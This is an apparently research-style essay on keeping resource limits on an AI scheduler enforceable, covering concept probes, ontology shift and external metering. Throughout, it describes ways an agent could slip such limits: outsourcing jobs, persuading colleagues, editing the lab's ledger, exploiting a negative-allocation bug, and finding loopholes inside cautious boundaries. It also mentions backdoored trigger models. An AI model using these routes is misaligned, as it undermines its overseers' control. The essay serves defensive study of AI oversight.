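These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case that defeats it, because they want a guarantee that holds whatever the predictor learns. Christiano put the chance that a method with that guarantee exists at perhaps 50%. Ordinary training might still produce a direct translator for the scheduler, but the developer couldn't confirm this by checking its answers against the same people's judgements.

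They also restrict the problem to questions with a clear answer that the model has the information to give. "Will the agent run jobs on machine 14 tonight?" could qualify. "Is a place in the queue a resource?" doesn't, because people who know all the facts still disagree. A question about dollars doesn't qualify either if the model keeps no record of them.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a named concept from a model's internal activity. It can be seen as a very simple reporter that answers only one question. To train a probe for processor-hours, engineers would:

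1. Collect several thousand situations for which they know the true number of hours.
2. Run the scheduler's model on each situation and record the numbers inside it, z₁, z₂ and so on.
3. Find weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a constant b, that make the reading below as close as possible to the true number.
4. Test the probe on situations that they didn't use for training.

reading = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

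Training the probe doesn't change the model. Engineers often add a penalty on the size of the probe's weights, which sets most of them to zero and makes the probe less likely to fit accidental patterns.

A common score for the test is r²:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an r² of 0. For example, suppose the scheduler spends nothing in half of the test situations and 1,200 dollars in the other half, but its internal state is the same in both. The probe must then give the same reading every time, and its best reading is the average, 600 dollars, so r² is 0.

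### What a probe's accuracy shows

An accurate probe shows that the model contains the information in a form the probe can read. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) explains why the form matters. A network can't add information about a situation that its input lacked, but it can make the information easier to extract. An encrypted picture, for example, contains the same information as the original in a form that is harder to read. McGrath and colleagues kept their probes simple because a complicated probe might compute the concept itself. A large network given the start and finish times of every job could calculate processor-hours whether or not the scheduler did.

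A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose the laboratory adds invoices to the scheduler's input, and the model represents spending but doesn't use it to make choices. A probe could read spending perfectly, but changing that representation wouldn't change what the scheduler buys. This may not matter if the developer only wants to compare the reading with a spending cap. But if the scheduler's performance doesn't depend on representing spending accurately, nothing in its training keeps the representation accurate in new situations.

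A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the concept. If the scheduler always bought outside time at night, a probe for spending could score well by detecting the time of day, and testing it on more records from the same months wouldn't reveal the mistake. McGrath and colleagues note that researchers usually address such confusions by changing either the situation or the network's internal numbers. But changing the situation usually changes several concepts at once. For instance, when the scheduler buys 60 hours, both its dollars and its hours change. Changing the internal numbers directly may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, and its later calculations may then make no sense.

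A low score is also hard to interpret, because the information may be absent or the model may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. McGrath and colleagues say there is no clear value of r² at which a concept is definitely present.

The choice of examples can affect the result too. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which different sets of examples led to inconsistent conclusions about the same network. A developer could check for this by training several probes on different months of records. Agreement between the probes would be reassuring, but they could all share the same mistake.

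### How AlphaZero learned about material

Chess is a useful test because a player's pieces, called material, are a resource. Pieces make moves available, and players can exchange them for other pieces or a better position. Players also compare them on an agreed scale, with a pawn worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, and a queen 9.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022, the journal version of the 2021 study) tracked what its network represented over a million training steps. The researchers took human concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose designers wrote formulas for material, king safety and other features, and added 116 concepts of their own. For most concepts, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another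 30,000. They repeated this at every layer and at many stages of training.

The baselines were probes trained on the raw board position, on an untrained network and on random labels. Many concepts were hard to read from the board or the untrained network, but about 32,000 steps of training made them much easier to read from the network.

In a separate test, they tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position, v, from the difference d between the two players' numbers of each type of piece:

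v ≈ tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. McGrath and colleagues fitted a second version using Stockfish's broader concepts. The table combines the results with their account of how the network developed.

| Training steps | What the network's evaluations reflected |
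|---|---|
| 0 | No human concept to a detectable degree |
| 2,000 | Material and space, the first concepts with a detectable effect |
| After 8,000 | Also king safety, threats and mobility, but only slightly |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | Material's importance, which the network mostly learned in this period |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility to a much greater degree |
| After 128,000 | Piece values close to those that human players use |

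Games between different versions fit this history. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version from 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, looked at these games before seeing the other results and judged that the earlier version had only a crude understanding of material and lost pieces in bad exchanges.

This method measures a resource by its role, valuing each piece by its effect on the network's evaluation. A laboratory could try the same with the scheduler by predicting its evaluations from the hours, dollars and passwords it holds. The weights would give a rough exchange rate between items that have no common unit. But the laboratory would have to supply its own list of resources, whereas McGrath and colleagues knew the types of piece in advance. The weights also show only correlation, so if the scheduler always acquired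 passwords and hours together, the method couldn't reliably tell how much each contributed to the evaluation.

### Where and when to take the reading

The probes also showed that a concept can become harder to read as training continues. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score was harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers than from earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either discarded the information after using it or converted it into a more complicated form. Engineers who looked only at the final layers could wrongly conclude that the network did not use material.

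A probe for Stockfish's total score, which combines material with other features, was accurate overall but badly wrong in a few positions. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues think the network had already taken the capture into account, whereas Stockfish leaves such sequences to a separate search.

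A probe for processor-hours could make a similar error by counting hours the scheduler was about to receive. The reading would be too high for a limit on current holdings but might be useful for a limit on what the agent can reach. The developer would need to know which quantity the probe measured before setting a limit.

### Concepts that players did not have

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might lack. They started with the program's own search, which compares possible continuations from a position. For each position, they took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and several worse ones. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal space that satisfied this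 condition at each step:

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

Here z is the list of internal numbers for a position, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The condition requires the quantity that v measures to be at least as high along the preferred continuation as along the worse ones. The researchers reversed this condition for plans that avoid something. Among the directions that met the condition, they chose one that used as few internal numbers as possible.

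They filtered the results in two ways:

- **Can another program learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new?** They checked whether they could reconstruct the direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

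Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
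| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample was small. Since all four players studied the solutions, we can't tell from the results whether they learned a particular concept or learned to expect unusual moves. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty.

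The value of a resource can depend on its surroundings, as one chess puzzle shows. AlphaZero, playing White, moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then trades its queen for a knight and a bishop. On the usual scale, it loses 9 points of material and gains 6. The trade gives White the better position because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. Without that pawn move, the same trade would leave White losing. A limit stated in points would count both trades as a net loss of three.

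Schut and colleagues never gave the grandmasters names for the concepts, and found the concepts hard to describe without oversimplifying. Engineers might be able to learn what queue credit means in the same way, by studying situations where it is high or low. That would help them predict the scheduler's behaviour, but not convert queue credit into dollars.

The search method could also help find resources that nobody has listed, since it looks for quantities that distinguish good plans from bad ones. Schut and colleagues didn't test this use. The method would probably find finished jobs as well as the means of finishing them, and a person would have to tell the two apart.

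### Do models share human concepts?

AlphaZero gives fairly strong evidence that a program can develop human concepts without copying people. It arrived at familiar piece values from self-play alone, and McGrath and colleagues found that concepts developed in much the same way when they retrained the network from a different random start. This adds to the evidence for convergence that Wentworth and Lorell collected.

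AlphaZero's concept of material is less surprising given that its input already divides the board into separate grids for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and kings. The network didn't have to learn that these pieces are different, only what they are worth. A scheduler whose records don't include invoices has a harder task, because nothing in its input separates bought time from free time.

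There is also evidence of divergence within chess. AlphaZero's representation of threats first became more like Stockfish's formula, then less like it as the network grew stronger. When McGrath and colleagues used a method that doesn't start from human concepts, they couldn't explain most of the patterns it found in the later layers. Separate training runs of equal length also developed different preferences, though this is a difference in choices rather than concepts. After the Ruy Lopez opening, four runs gave one of Black's standard replies probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%.

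Schut and colleagues gave the network equal numbers of positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games, then counted the independent directions each set spanned in the network's internal space. In one late layer, the human positions spanned 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's spanned 8,269. At the input, the human positions spanned slightly more, 730 against 728, so the extra directions for AlphaZero's positions in the late layer didn't come from greater variety on the board. They treat the number of directions as only a rough guide to the number of concepts.

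McGrath and colleagues trained and tested their probes on human games, which let them compare stages of AlphaZero's training fairly. Their scores therefore don't show how accurate the probes would be on positions that only AlphaZero reaches. A resource limit that relies on a probe has the same problem, because the developer most needs an accurate reading when the agent does something unlike the probe's training examples.

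Before relying on a probe, the laboratory could test for this by training the probe only on situations in which the scheduler used the laboratory's own machines, then testing it on purchases from the outside provider. If the readings were wrong, the probe would have learned something narrower than processor-hours. If they were right, the probe would also work for purchases, but it might still fail when the scheduler borrowed a colleague's machine.

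## Keeping the concept when the model changes

Suppose the laboratory has a probe that reads processor-hours accurately from the scheduler's model, and then retrains the scheduler on another year of records. Retraining may move the concept to a different place in the model's internal activity, and the developer would then have to find it again. The problem is harder if the new model divides the world in a way that no longer includes the concept.

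### Four changes to a resource concept

Pärnpuu (2016) argues in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that ontology shift is several problems, some much easier than others, though researchers have treated it as one. For a resource limit, it helps to separate four kinds of change. The examples in the table are invented.

| Change | Old model | New model | Effect on the limit |
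|---|---|---|---|
| Split | One quantity for processor-hours | Separate quantities for hours on fast and slow machines | The developer has to add the parts together |
| Merger | Separate quantities for dollars and hours | Only queue credit | No formula recovers the dollars |
| Disappearance | "Priority points", inferred because some jobs start early | A timer that restarts the queue, which explains the early starts | The limit refers to nothing |
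| New kind | Machines and money | Also favours that other laboratories owe in return for spare machine time | The limit leaves out the favours |

A split is usually the easiest change to repair. In philosophy, a "bridge law" connects a term in one theory to terms in another, and Pärnpuu gives the molecular theory of heat as a case where this works well. Here the bridge law would be that old processor-hours equal fast hours plus slow hours. A bridge law is harder to write when very different things can play the same role, as when humans and chimpanzees both feel pain but have different brains. Resources present the same difficulty because they share a role but no common structure.

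Pärnpuu discusses disappearance under the name "warrantless goals", using the example of a system that must find somebody's sister when there is no sister. A limit on priority points could lapse. But the developer may have written it to stop the scheduler from pushing ahead of colleagues, and that purpose still makes sense in the new model.

The damage also depends on whether anyone notices it. Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, of how dangerous different effects of an ontology shift on an agent's goal would be. Armstrong considered the danger low if the goal became so scrambled that the agent couldn't influence it, and greatest if the shift added a lot of noise, because people would struggle to detect it. The same seems true of limits. If the retrained scheduler's budget check stops with an error message, somebody will fix it that day, but if it reports 70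 hours when the true figure is 110, the mistake could last for months.

### Translating values between two models

De Blanc proposed a way to calculate the translation from the structure of the two models, without relying on the names of their states. He used finite-state models, which work as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action x from a fixed set.
2. The model moves to one of a finite number of hidden states. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state, depending on the current one.
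3. The agent makes an observation. A matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both use the same actions and observations. The translation is a matrix φ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. If U is a row of values for the old states, Uφ gives each new state the average of those values, weighted by these probabilities.

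To choose φ, de Blanc looks for the closest thing to an exact one-to-one match. He adds a second matrix, called ψ here, that translates old states into new ones, and picks φ and ψ together to minimise:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is 0 when they are identical. The term with T₁ˣ on the left tests whether the old model can stand in for the new one. It translates a new state into old states, applies the action in the old model, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. The term with A₁ on the left compares the observations, and the remaining two terms run the same tests in the other direction. (The observation terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because his printed formula multiplies matrices of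 incompatible sizes.)

### The corridor with an extra place

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

His program started from random values and improved them step by step. It found several different solutions, and this was the best φ from ten runs:

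| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The goal's old values were (0, 0, 0, 1), and multiplying them by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent still heads for the right end.

A limit on one of the middle places does less well. Suppose there is a charging point at the old second place, and the developer allows the agent 60 minutes there. A quantity that counts only this place has the old values (0, 1, 0, 0), which become:

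(0, 1, 0, 0) × φ = (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0)

If the agent spends 100 minutes in the new third place, the translated limit counts about 50 of them. If the charger turns out to be there, the agent has exceeded the original limit by 40 minutes without breaking the translated one. If the charger is elsewhere, about 50 minutes have been counted against the agent that it didn't spend at the charger. The figure of 0.503 comes from the symmetry of the corridor and isn't evidence about where the charger is.

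A broader limit translates almost perfectly. If the developer had restricted time at either of the two middle places, the old values would be (0, 1, 1, 0) and the new ones (0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0). The agent can see whether it is at an end, so "not at an end" means the same in both models. The middle places differ from one another only in the number of steps to each end, and the discovery changed those numbers.

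De Blanc observes that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds exactly or almost exactly for the ends. But a round trip from the new second or fourth place returns to the same place with a probability of only 0.715, and one from the new third place with a probability of 0.276.

Averaging causes a different problem after a merger. Suppose φ translates one state of the scheduler's new model into two old states with equal probability, one in which the scheduler has spent nothing and one in which it has spent 1,200 dollars. The translated spending is 600 dollars, which is under a 1,000-dollar cap, even though there is a 50% chance that the scheduler has exceeded it. The developer would do better to translate a quantity that is 1 when the scheduler is over the cap and 0 otherwise. Its translated value is 0.5, the probability that the scheduler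 is over the cap.

The method cannot account for new kinds of resource. Each column of φ must sum to 1, so every new state corresponds to some mixture of old ones. A state in which other laboratories owe the scheduler ten favours would probably get the same value as an otherwise identical state without those favours.

De Blanc presents this as a first attempt. He calls the method ad hoc, notes that it is too slow for large models, and leaves continuous models and agents whose sensors change to later work. The method therefore doesn't cover a model like MuZero's, whose hidden state is many continuous numbers.

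### Goals defined on observations

Goals defined on an agent's observations need no translation, but de Blanc rejects them because observations are only a proxy for what happens in the world. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, which tries to maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the same distinction with a sandwich. An agent that should put a sandwich in a room could instead put a photograph in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. They suggest having a person place a real sandwich in the room and recording the state G that the agent's model is then in. The agent would score any other state S by its closeness to G:

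U(S) = −‖f(S) − f(G)‖²

Here f reduces a state to a few numbers, which the agent chooses so that they predict future observations well. The photograph and the sandwich look the same now but would look different if the camera moved, so f should separate them. But f might not separate a real sandwich from a virtual-reality feed that responds correctly to every movement. For that case, Taylor and colleagues proposed allowing f to change only slowly from one moment to the next, but had not tested this.

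A developer could define a spending limit in the same way, by making a real purchase and recording the state of the scheduler's model. But G and f both belong to the current model, so after an ontology shift somebody would have to repeat the purchase and check that the new model still represented it.

### Different models with the same predictions

An AI's ontology can change while its predictions stay the same. Wentworth and Lorell ask which latent variables the new ontology must still contain in that case. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables.

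Both agents' latent variables have to satisfy a condition called mediation. Once an agent knows the value of its latent variable Λ, learning about X₁ tells it nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent variable Λ satisfies a further condition, redundancy, if an observer can work out its value from either part alone. That is, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

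Temperature is the standard example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy holds approximately. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in the other, so mediation holds approximately too.

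Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, exactly when hers is natural. The argument has two halves:

- **A natural latent always translates.** Bob's variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's variable can be read from either part, so it belongs to what they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it.
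- **Nothing else is sure to translate.** Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₂ adds nothing about X₁ once he knows X₁. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

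This guarantees that a translation exists, but as Wentworth and Lorell point out, the agents still have to find it. A developer would therefore need a new probe, or some other form of ontology identification, each time the model changed.

### Two ledgers and two stocks

Applying the theorem to resources suggests which quantities a developer can expect to keep, although the theorem itself isn't about resources. Suppose the laboratory and its bank both record the balance of the scheduler's account. Anyone can read the balance from either ledger, so it satisfies redundancy. If the ledgers have nothing else in common, it also satisfies mediation and is a natural latent.

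If both ledgers also show the date of the last payment, the balance alone no longer explains everything they share. But you can still read the balance from either ledger, and this redundancy is all that the half of the proof guaranteeing translation requires of Alice's variable. You can therefore still work out the balance from any model that fully accounts for the connection between the ledgers.

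Now suppose the scheduler holds two independent stocks, such as one reservation with each of two providers, and each stock is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The developer wants to limit the total. If the stock with one provider is 1, the total is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so 1 bit remains unknown:

H(total | one stock) = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

The total therefore fails the redundancy condition. It also fails the mediation condition, because someone who knows the total is 1 can work out each stock from the other. Since the stocks are independent, another model could predict them perfectly without any latent variable connecting them, and that model would have nothing corresponding to the total.

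This matters because many resource limits apply to totals. The scheduler's processor-hours are the sum of hours on the laboratory's machines and hours at the provider, and a new model won't necessarily represent that sum. The developer might do better to limit or track each component separately, choosing components that leave traces in at least two places, and add them outside the model. If the agent observes both stocks directly, the sum can be calculated from its observations.

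### When predictions change

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a translation only when the old and new models make the same predictions about the two parts of the world. Retraining is usually meant to improve predictions, so this condition often fails when a developer needs it to hold. In the corridor, for example, the four-place model predicts that an agent starting at the left end will see the right end after three moves to the right, and the five-place model predicts that it won't. A developer can still use de Blanc's method when the models disagree, but it doesn't guarantee a good translation.

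The premise allows the models to disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts compatible with future theories, provided the old theory was right about the relevant parts of the world. For example, scientists can keep the concept of temperature under a new theory of molecules if separate portions of a gas still give matching readings. For the scheduler, a better forecast of tomorrow's queue wouldn't affect the two ledgers.

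But some discoveries are about the ledgers themselves. If the scheduler learns that it can edit the laboratory's copy, it can predict situations in which the laboratory's ledger shows 1,000 dollars and the bank's shows nothing. It can then no longer read "the balance" from either ledger.

Even the approximate version of the theorem offers limited protection here. Suppose the balance is equally likely to be high or low, and the bank's ledger is wrong at random 1% of the time. Knowing either ledger's entry then leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other's, and the theorem limits the uncertainty after translation to about 0.16 bits. But these figures are averages over what normally happens, and an agent that can choose when the ledgers disagree could make them disagree every time it spent money.

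### Counting whatever might be the resource

A developer could respond that a limit doesn't need an exact translation, because it can count everything that might be the resource and so be wrong only in the safe direction. In the corridor, this means replacing 0.503 with 1, so that time in the new third place counts fully towards the charging limit.

The same approach can keep a limit in force after a merger. A cap on queue credit couldn't enforce the 1,000-dollar limit exactly, because the same credit could come from free or bought hours. But each job takes two hours and an hour costs at most 20 dollars, so one unit of credit represents at most 40 dollars of spending. If the developer caps queue credit at 25, the scheduler can't spend more than 1,000 dollars on those jobs, whichever machines it uses.

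The cap makes the scheduler less useful. On a night when the laboratory has 80 free processor-hours, the scheduler could finish 40 jobs without spending anything, but it has to stop at 25. The cap also depends on an assumed maximum price, so if the provider starts charging 30 dollars an hour, the developer has to lower the cap to 16 jobs.

Taylor and colleagues discuss defining goals with cautious definitions that they call conservative concepts. Suppose a system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things, and must then make one. If it learns the simplest definition that fits, it may make a tiny screwdriver because that is cheaper to make. If it learns the narrowest definition, only exact copies of the examples will count, and it may conclude that it can't make a screwdriver at all. They want a definition between these two, and suggest one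 that accepts only things that are unambiguously screwdrivers.

A limit on an AI's resources should count doubtful cases as resources. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses a number puzzle in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and 4, 14 and 28 are not. Both "all odd numbers" and the more conservative "odd numbers from 3 to 19" fit. The narrower rule is safer for a goal because it keeps the agent close to approved examples. If the numbers were possible resources, however, that rule would leave 21 uncounted. A cautious developer would instead draw the narrow boundary around the harmless examples, such as "even numbers from 4 to 28", and count everything else as a resource.

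The reversed version has its own extreme. If the scheduler could do freely only what exactly matched a past harmless action, every new job list would count as a resource and it would soon have to stop work. How far to go depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. One reader of the Arbital page proposed penalising the more dangerous mistake 100 times as heavily. If missing a resource is 100 times as bad as counting something harmless, and p is the probability that an item is a resource, the developer should count it when:

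100p > 1 − p, or p > 1/101

Anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a resource would then use up the budget. That could include most of what a scheduler does in an unfamiliar situation.

Asking people about doubtful cases would be less restrictive. Arbital suggests that an agent could flag unusual steps in a plan for the user to check, and Taylor and colleagues describe methods that keep several plausible definitions and ask for a label when the definitions conflict. A scheduler could ask the first time a plan involved borrowed machine time. But users would have to understand what they were approving, and they might stop reading carefully if the scheduler asked 200 times a day.

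Conservative counting also can't rule out every loophole. Arbital warns that a powerful enough search may find a dangerous case inside even a cautious boundary. Under a limit on resources, the agent would search among the things the developer had classified as harmless. These might include a message to another laboratory, because no earlier message had brought in machine time.

### Do probes survive retraining?

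Researchers have measured how well a probe or concept direction works after a model changes. A concept direction is a direction in the model's internal space along which its activity differs between, say, true and false statements. Most of the tests involve language models and concepts such as truth or harm, and none of the studies discussed here tested the concept of a resource.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. It then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models derived from that base. One was a chat model that the base model's developer had trained to follow instructions. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on text written by its stronger reasoning model, R1.

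The score was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe request gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen safe one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One test used safe questions that deliberately contain alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a computer program. On this test, the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 with the base models, and the scores changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 with the derived models. On a separate set of requests from other sources, the change from base to derived models was between −0.015 and +0.053.

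The probes kept working although the direction separating unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos calculated that, under simple assumptions about the data, a 30-degree turn alone would leave a probe with 87% of the separation between the two classes. On the distilled models, the probes kept between 88% and 98%, more than predicted from the angle in all four families. Part of the turn may not have affected the probes, because changes at right angles to a probe's weights don't alter its output.

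A limit needs a cut-off, whereas AUC depends only on the order of the readings, so a result about cut-offs is more worrying here. Tsatsos applied each probe's default cut-off to benign requests that sound harmful. The probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of these on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Even without a change of model, a cut-off that caught 90% of unsafe requests in the training set caught only 19% to 34% of the requests labelled toxic in the separate set.

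A probe for processor-hours could fail in the same way. Suppose that after retraining it reads 30 hours too low in every situation. The readings would stay in the same order, so AUC wouldn't change. But a scheduler holding 125 hours would get a reading of 95 and pass a 100-hour limit.

A probe can also keep working after the model is retrained without measuring the intended concept. On the separate set of requests, a classifier given only the text scored 0.640, and the base-model probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The probes were probably detecting, at least partly, the appearance of harm. A spending probe that actually detected the time of day might transfer perfectly to the next version of the model and still be wrong.

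### Concepts that training targets

How well a probe transfers also depends on the concept it detects. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A probe for distinguishing true from false statements transferred well. Across six sets of statements, the accuracy of a probe from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B differed from that of the instruction-trained model's own probe by between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points.

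The direction associated with refusing requests transferred badly. Du and colleagues tried to prevent refusals of harmful requests by removing it from the model's internal activity, and to cause refusals of harmless requests by adding it. The table shows how often the instruction-trained Llama model refused.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
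|---|---|---|
| No change made | 98% | 0% |
| The same model | 1% | 100% |
| Another model fine-tuned from the same base | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

This doesn't contradict Tsatsos, who measured whether a probe could recognise harmful requests, not whether a model refused them. A likely explanation for the difference between truth and refusal is that the base model had already learned about truth, whereas the further training was meant to change refusals. If so, a resource concept might survive retraining on another year of job records but change when the developer trains the scheduler to respect its budget. That would be awkward, because the developer would most want to compare readings from before and after budget training.

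Du and colleagues also copied internal representations of facts between the base model and the further-trained model. Representations from the base model almost always worked in the further-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that the further training kept the old representations and added new ones. A probe from before the further training could therefore still read the old representations correctly but miss the new ones.

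### Moving a concept to a different model

The laboratory might also replace the scheduler with a model that shares no history with the old one. Reusing a probe directly is then much less promising. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models deliberately trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. Directions that detected this worked across models with different hidden goals when the models were built from the same base model, but not when the base models differed.

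An alternative is to first calculate a translation between the two models' internal spaces. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) does this for concept directions that researchers use to steer a model's output. The translated directions kept much of their effect, and a simple method that rotates one space to match the other did well. Directions calculated within the target model were still the strongest in most settings. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports successful transfers from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. That method works if the parts of the models that turn internal activity into words have a similar geometry.

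In most of these tests, researchers checked whether an old direction or probe could still find a concept that they had good reason to expect in both models. This covers cases where the concept's representation has moved, but a rotation can't separate dollars from hours after a model has merged them, or add a category for favours to a probe that never had one.

Where the concept has only moved, Tsatsos recommends testing the transfer directly and recalibrating the threshold on new data. The laboratory could compare the old probe's readings from the retrained scheduler with a source outside the model, such as the cluster's accounting log.

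## Checking a resource limit from outside

The cluster's accounting log still counts processor-hours correctly after the laboratory retrains the scheduler, because the count doesn't depend on the scheduler's internals. Operating systems limit ordinary programs in the same way. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) explains that the operating system gives each program a share of memory, processor time and file handles, and can stop a program that exceeds its share, whatever the program is trying to do.

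An outside meter can work without the AI's ontology, but it needs a human one because somebody has to decide what to count and where. It therefore misses resources that people haven't named and resources that someone else holds on the agent's behalf.

### What a meter has to specify

A meter needs a quantity to count, a boundary within which to count it, and a rule for attributing use to the agent. Suppose the laboratory wants to limit the scheduler's electricity and puts a meter on one machine. The machine draws 200 watts when idle and 500 watts when it runs two similar jobs, one for the scheduler and one for a colleague. If the idle power counts against nobody, the scheduler's share is 150 watts. If the two users split it, the share is 250 watts. Over ten hours, the same job counts as either 1.5 or 2.5 kilowatt-hours, depending on the rule. Sending the job to the outside provider would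 reduce the scheduler's reading to zero, because the provider's machines are outside the boundary.

Resource use is harder to attribute when an agent passes work to a helper program. *Concordat* (2026), software for running language-model agents, gives the helper an allowance and deducts the same amount from the budget of the agent that started it. *Agent libOS* (2026) charges everything a helper uses to both the helper and every program above it in the chain.

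Suppose the scheduler has 100 processor-hours and starts two helpers. With a split budget, it could give each helper 30 hours and keep 40. With charges that pass up the chain, an hour used by either helper also counts against the scheduler, so the three can use at most 100 hours in total. Either rule prevents the scheduler from getting more hours by starting another helper. But neither rule covers a helper that runs outside the metered system, or a colleague whom the scheduler persuades to run its jobs.

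Small accounting errors can defeat a good rule. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent with an allowance of 100 could give a helper −50 and end up with 150. The next version fixed this.

The meter also has to act before the agent uses the resource. *Agent libOS* can reserve the maximum an operation might use, then replace that figure with the measured amount. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the maximum as used. This may overcount, which is the safer error, but even correct accounting can't reverse an action that has already affected the outside world.

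### Energy, computation, money and access

The table compares four quantities that the laboratory could meter.

| Meter | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Any program running on the metered machines | Work on other machines, and small items such as keys |
| Computation | Processor time and calls to tools inside the metered system | Time on borrowed machines |
| Money | Anything bought through the metered accounts | Favours, free services and purchases on other people's accounts |
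| Access rights | Permissions that the organisation granted and recorded | Shared passwords, and accounts that one permission opens indirectly |

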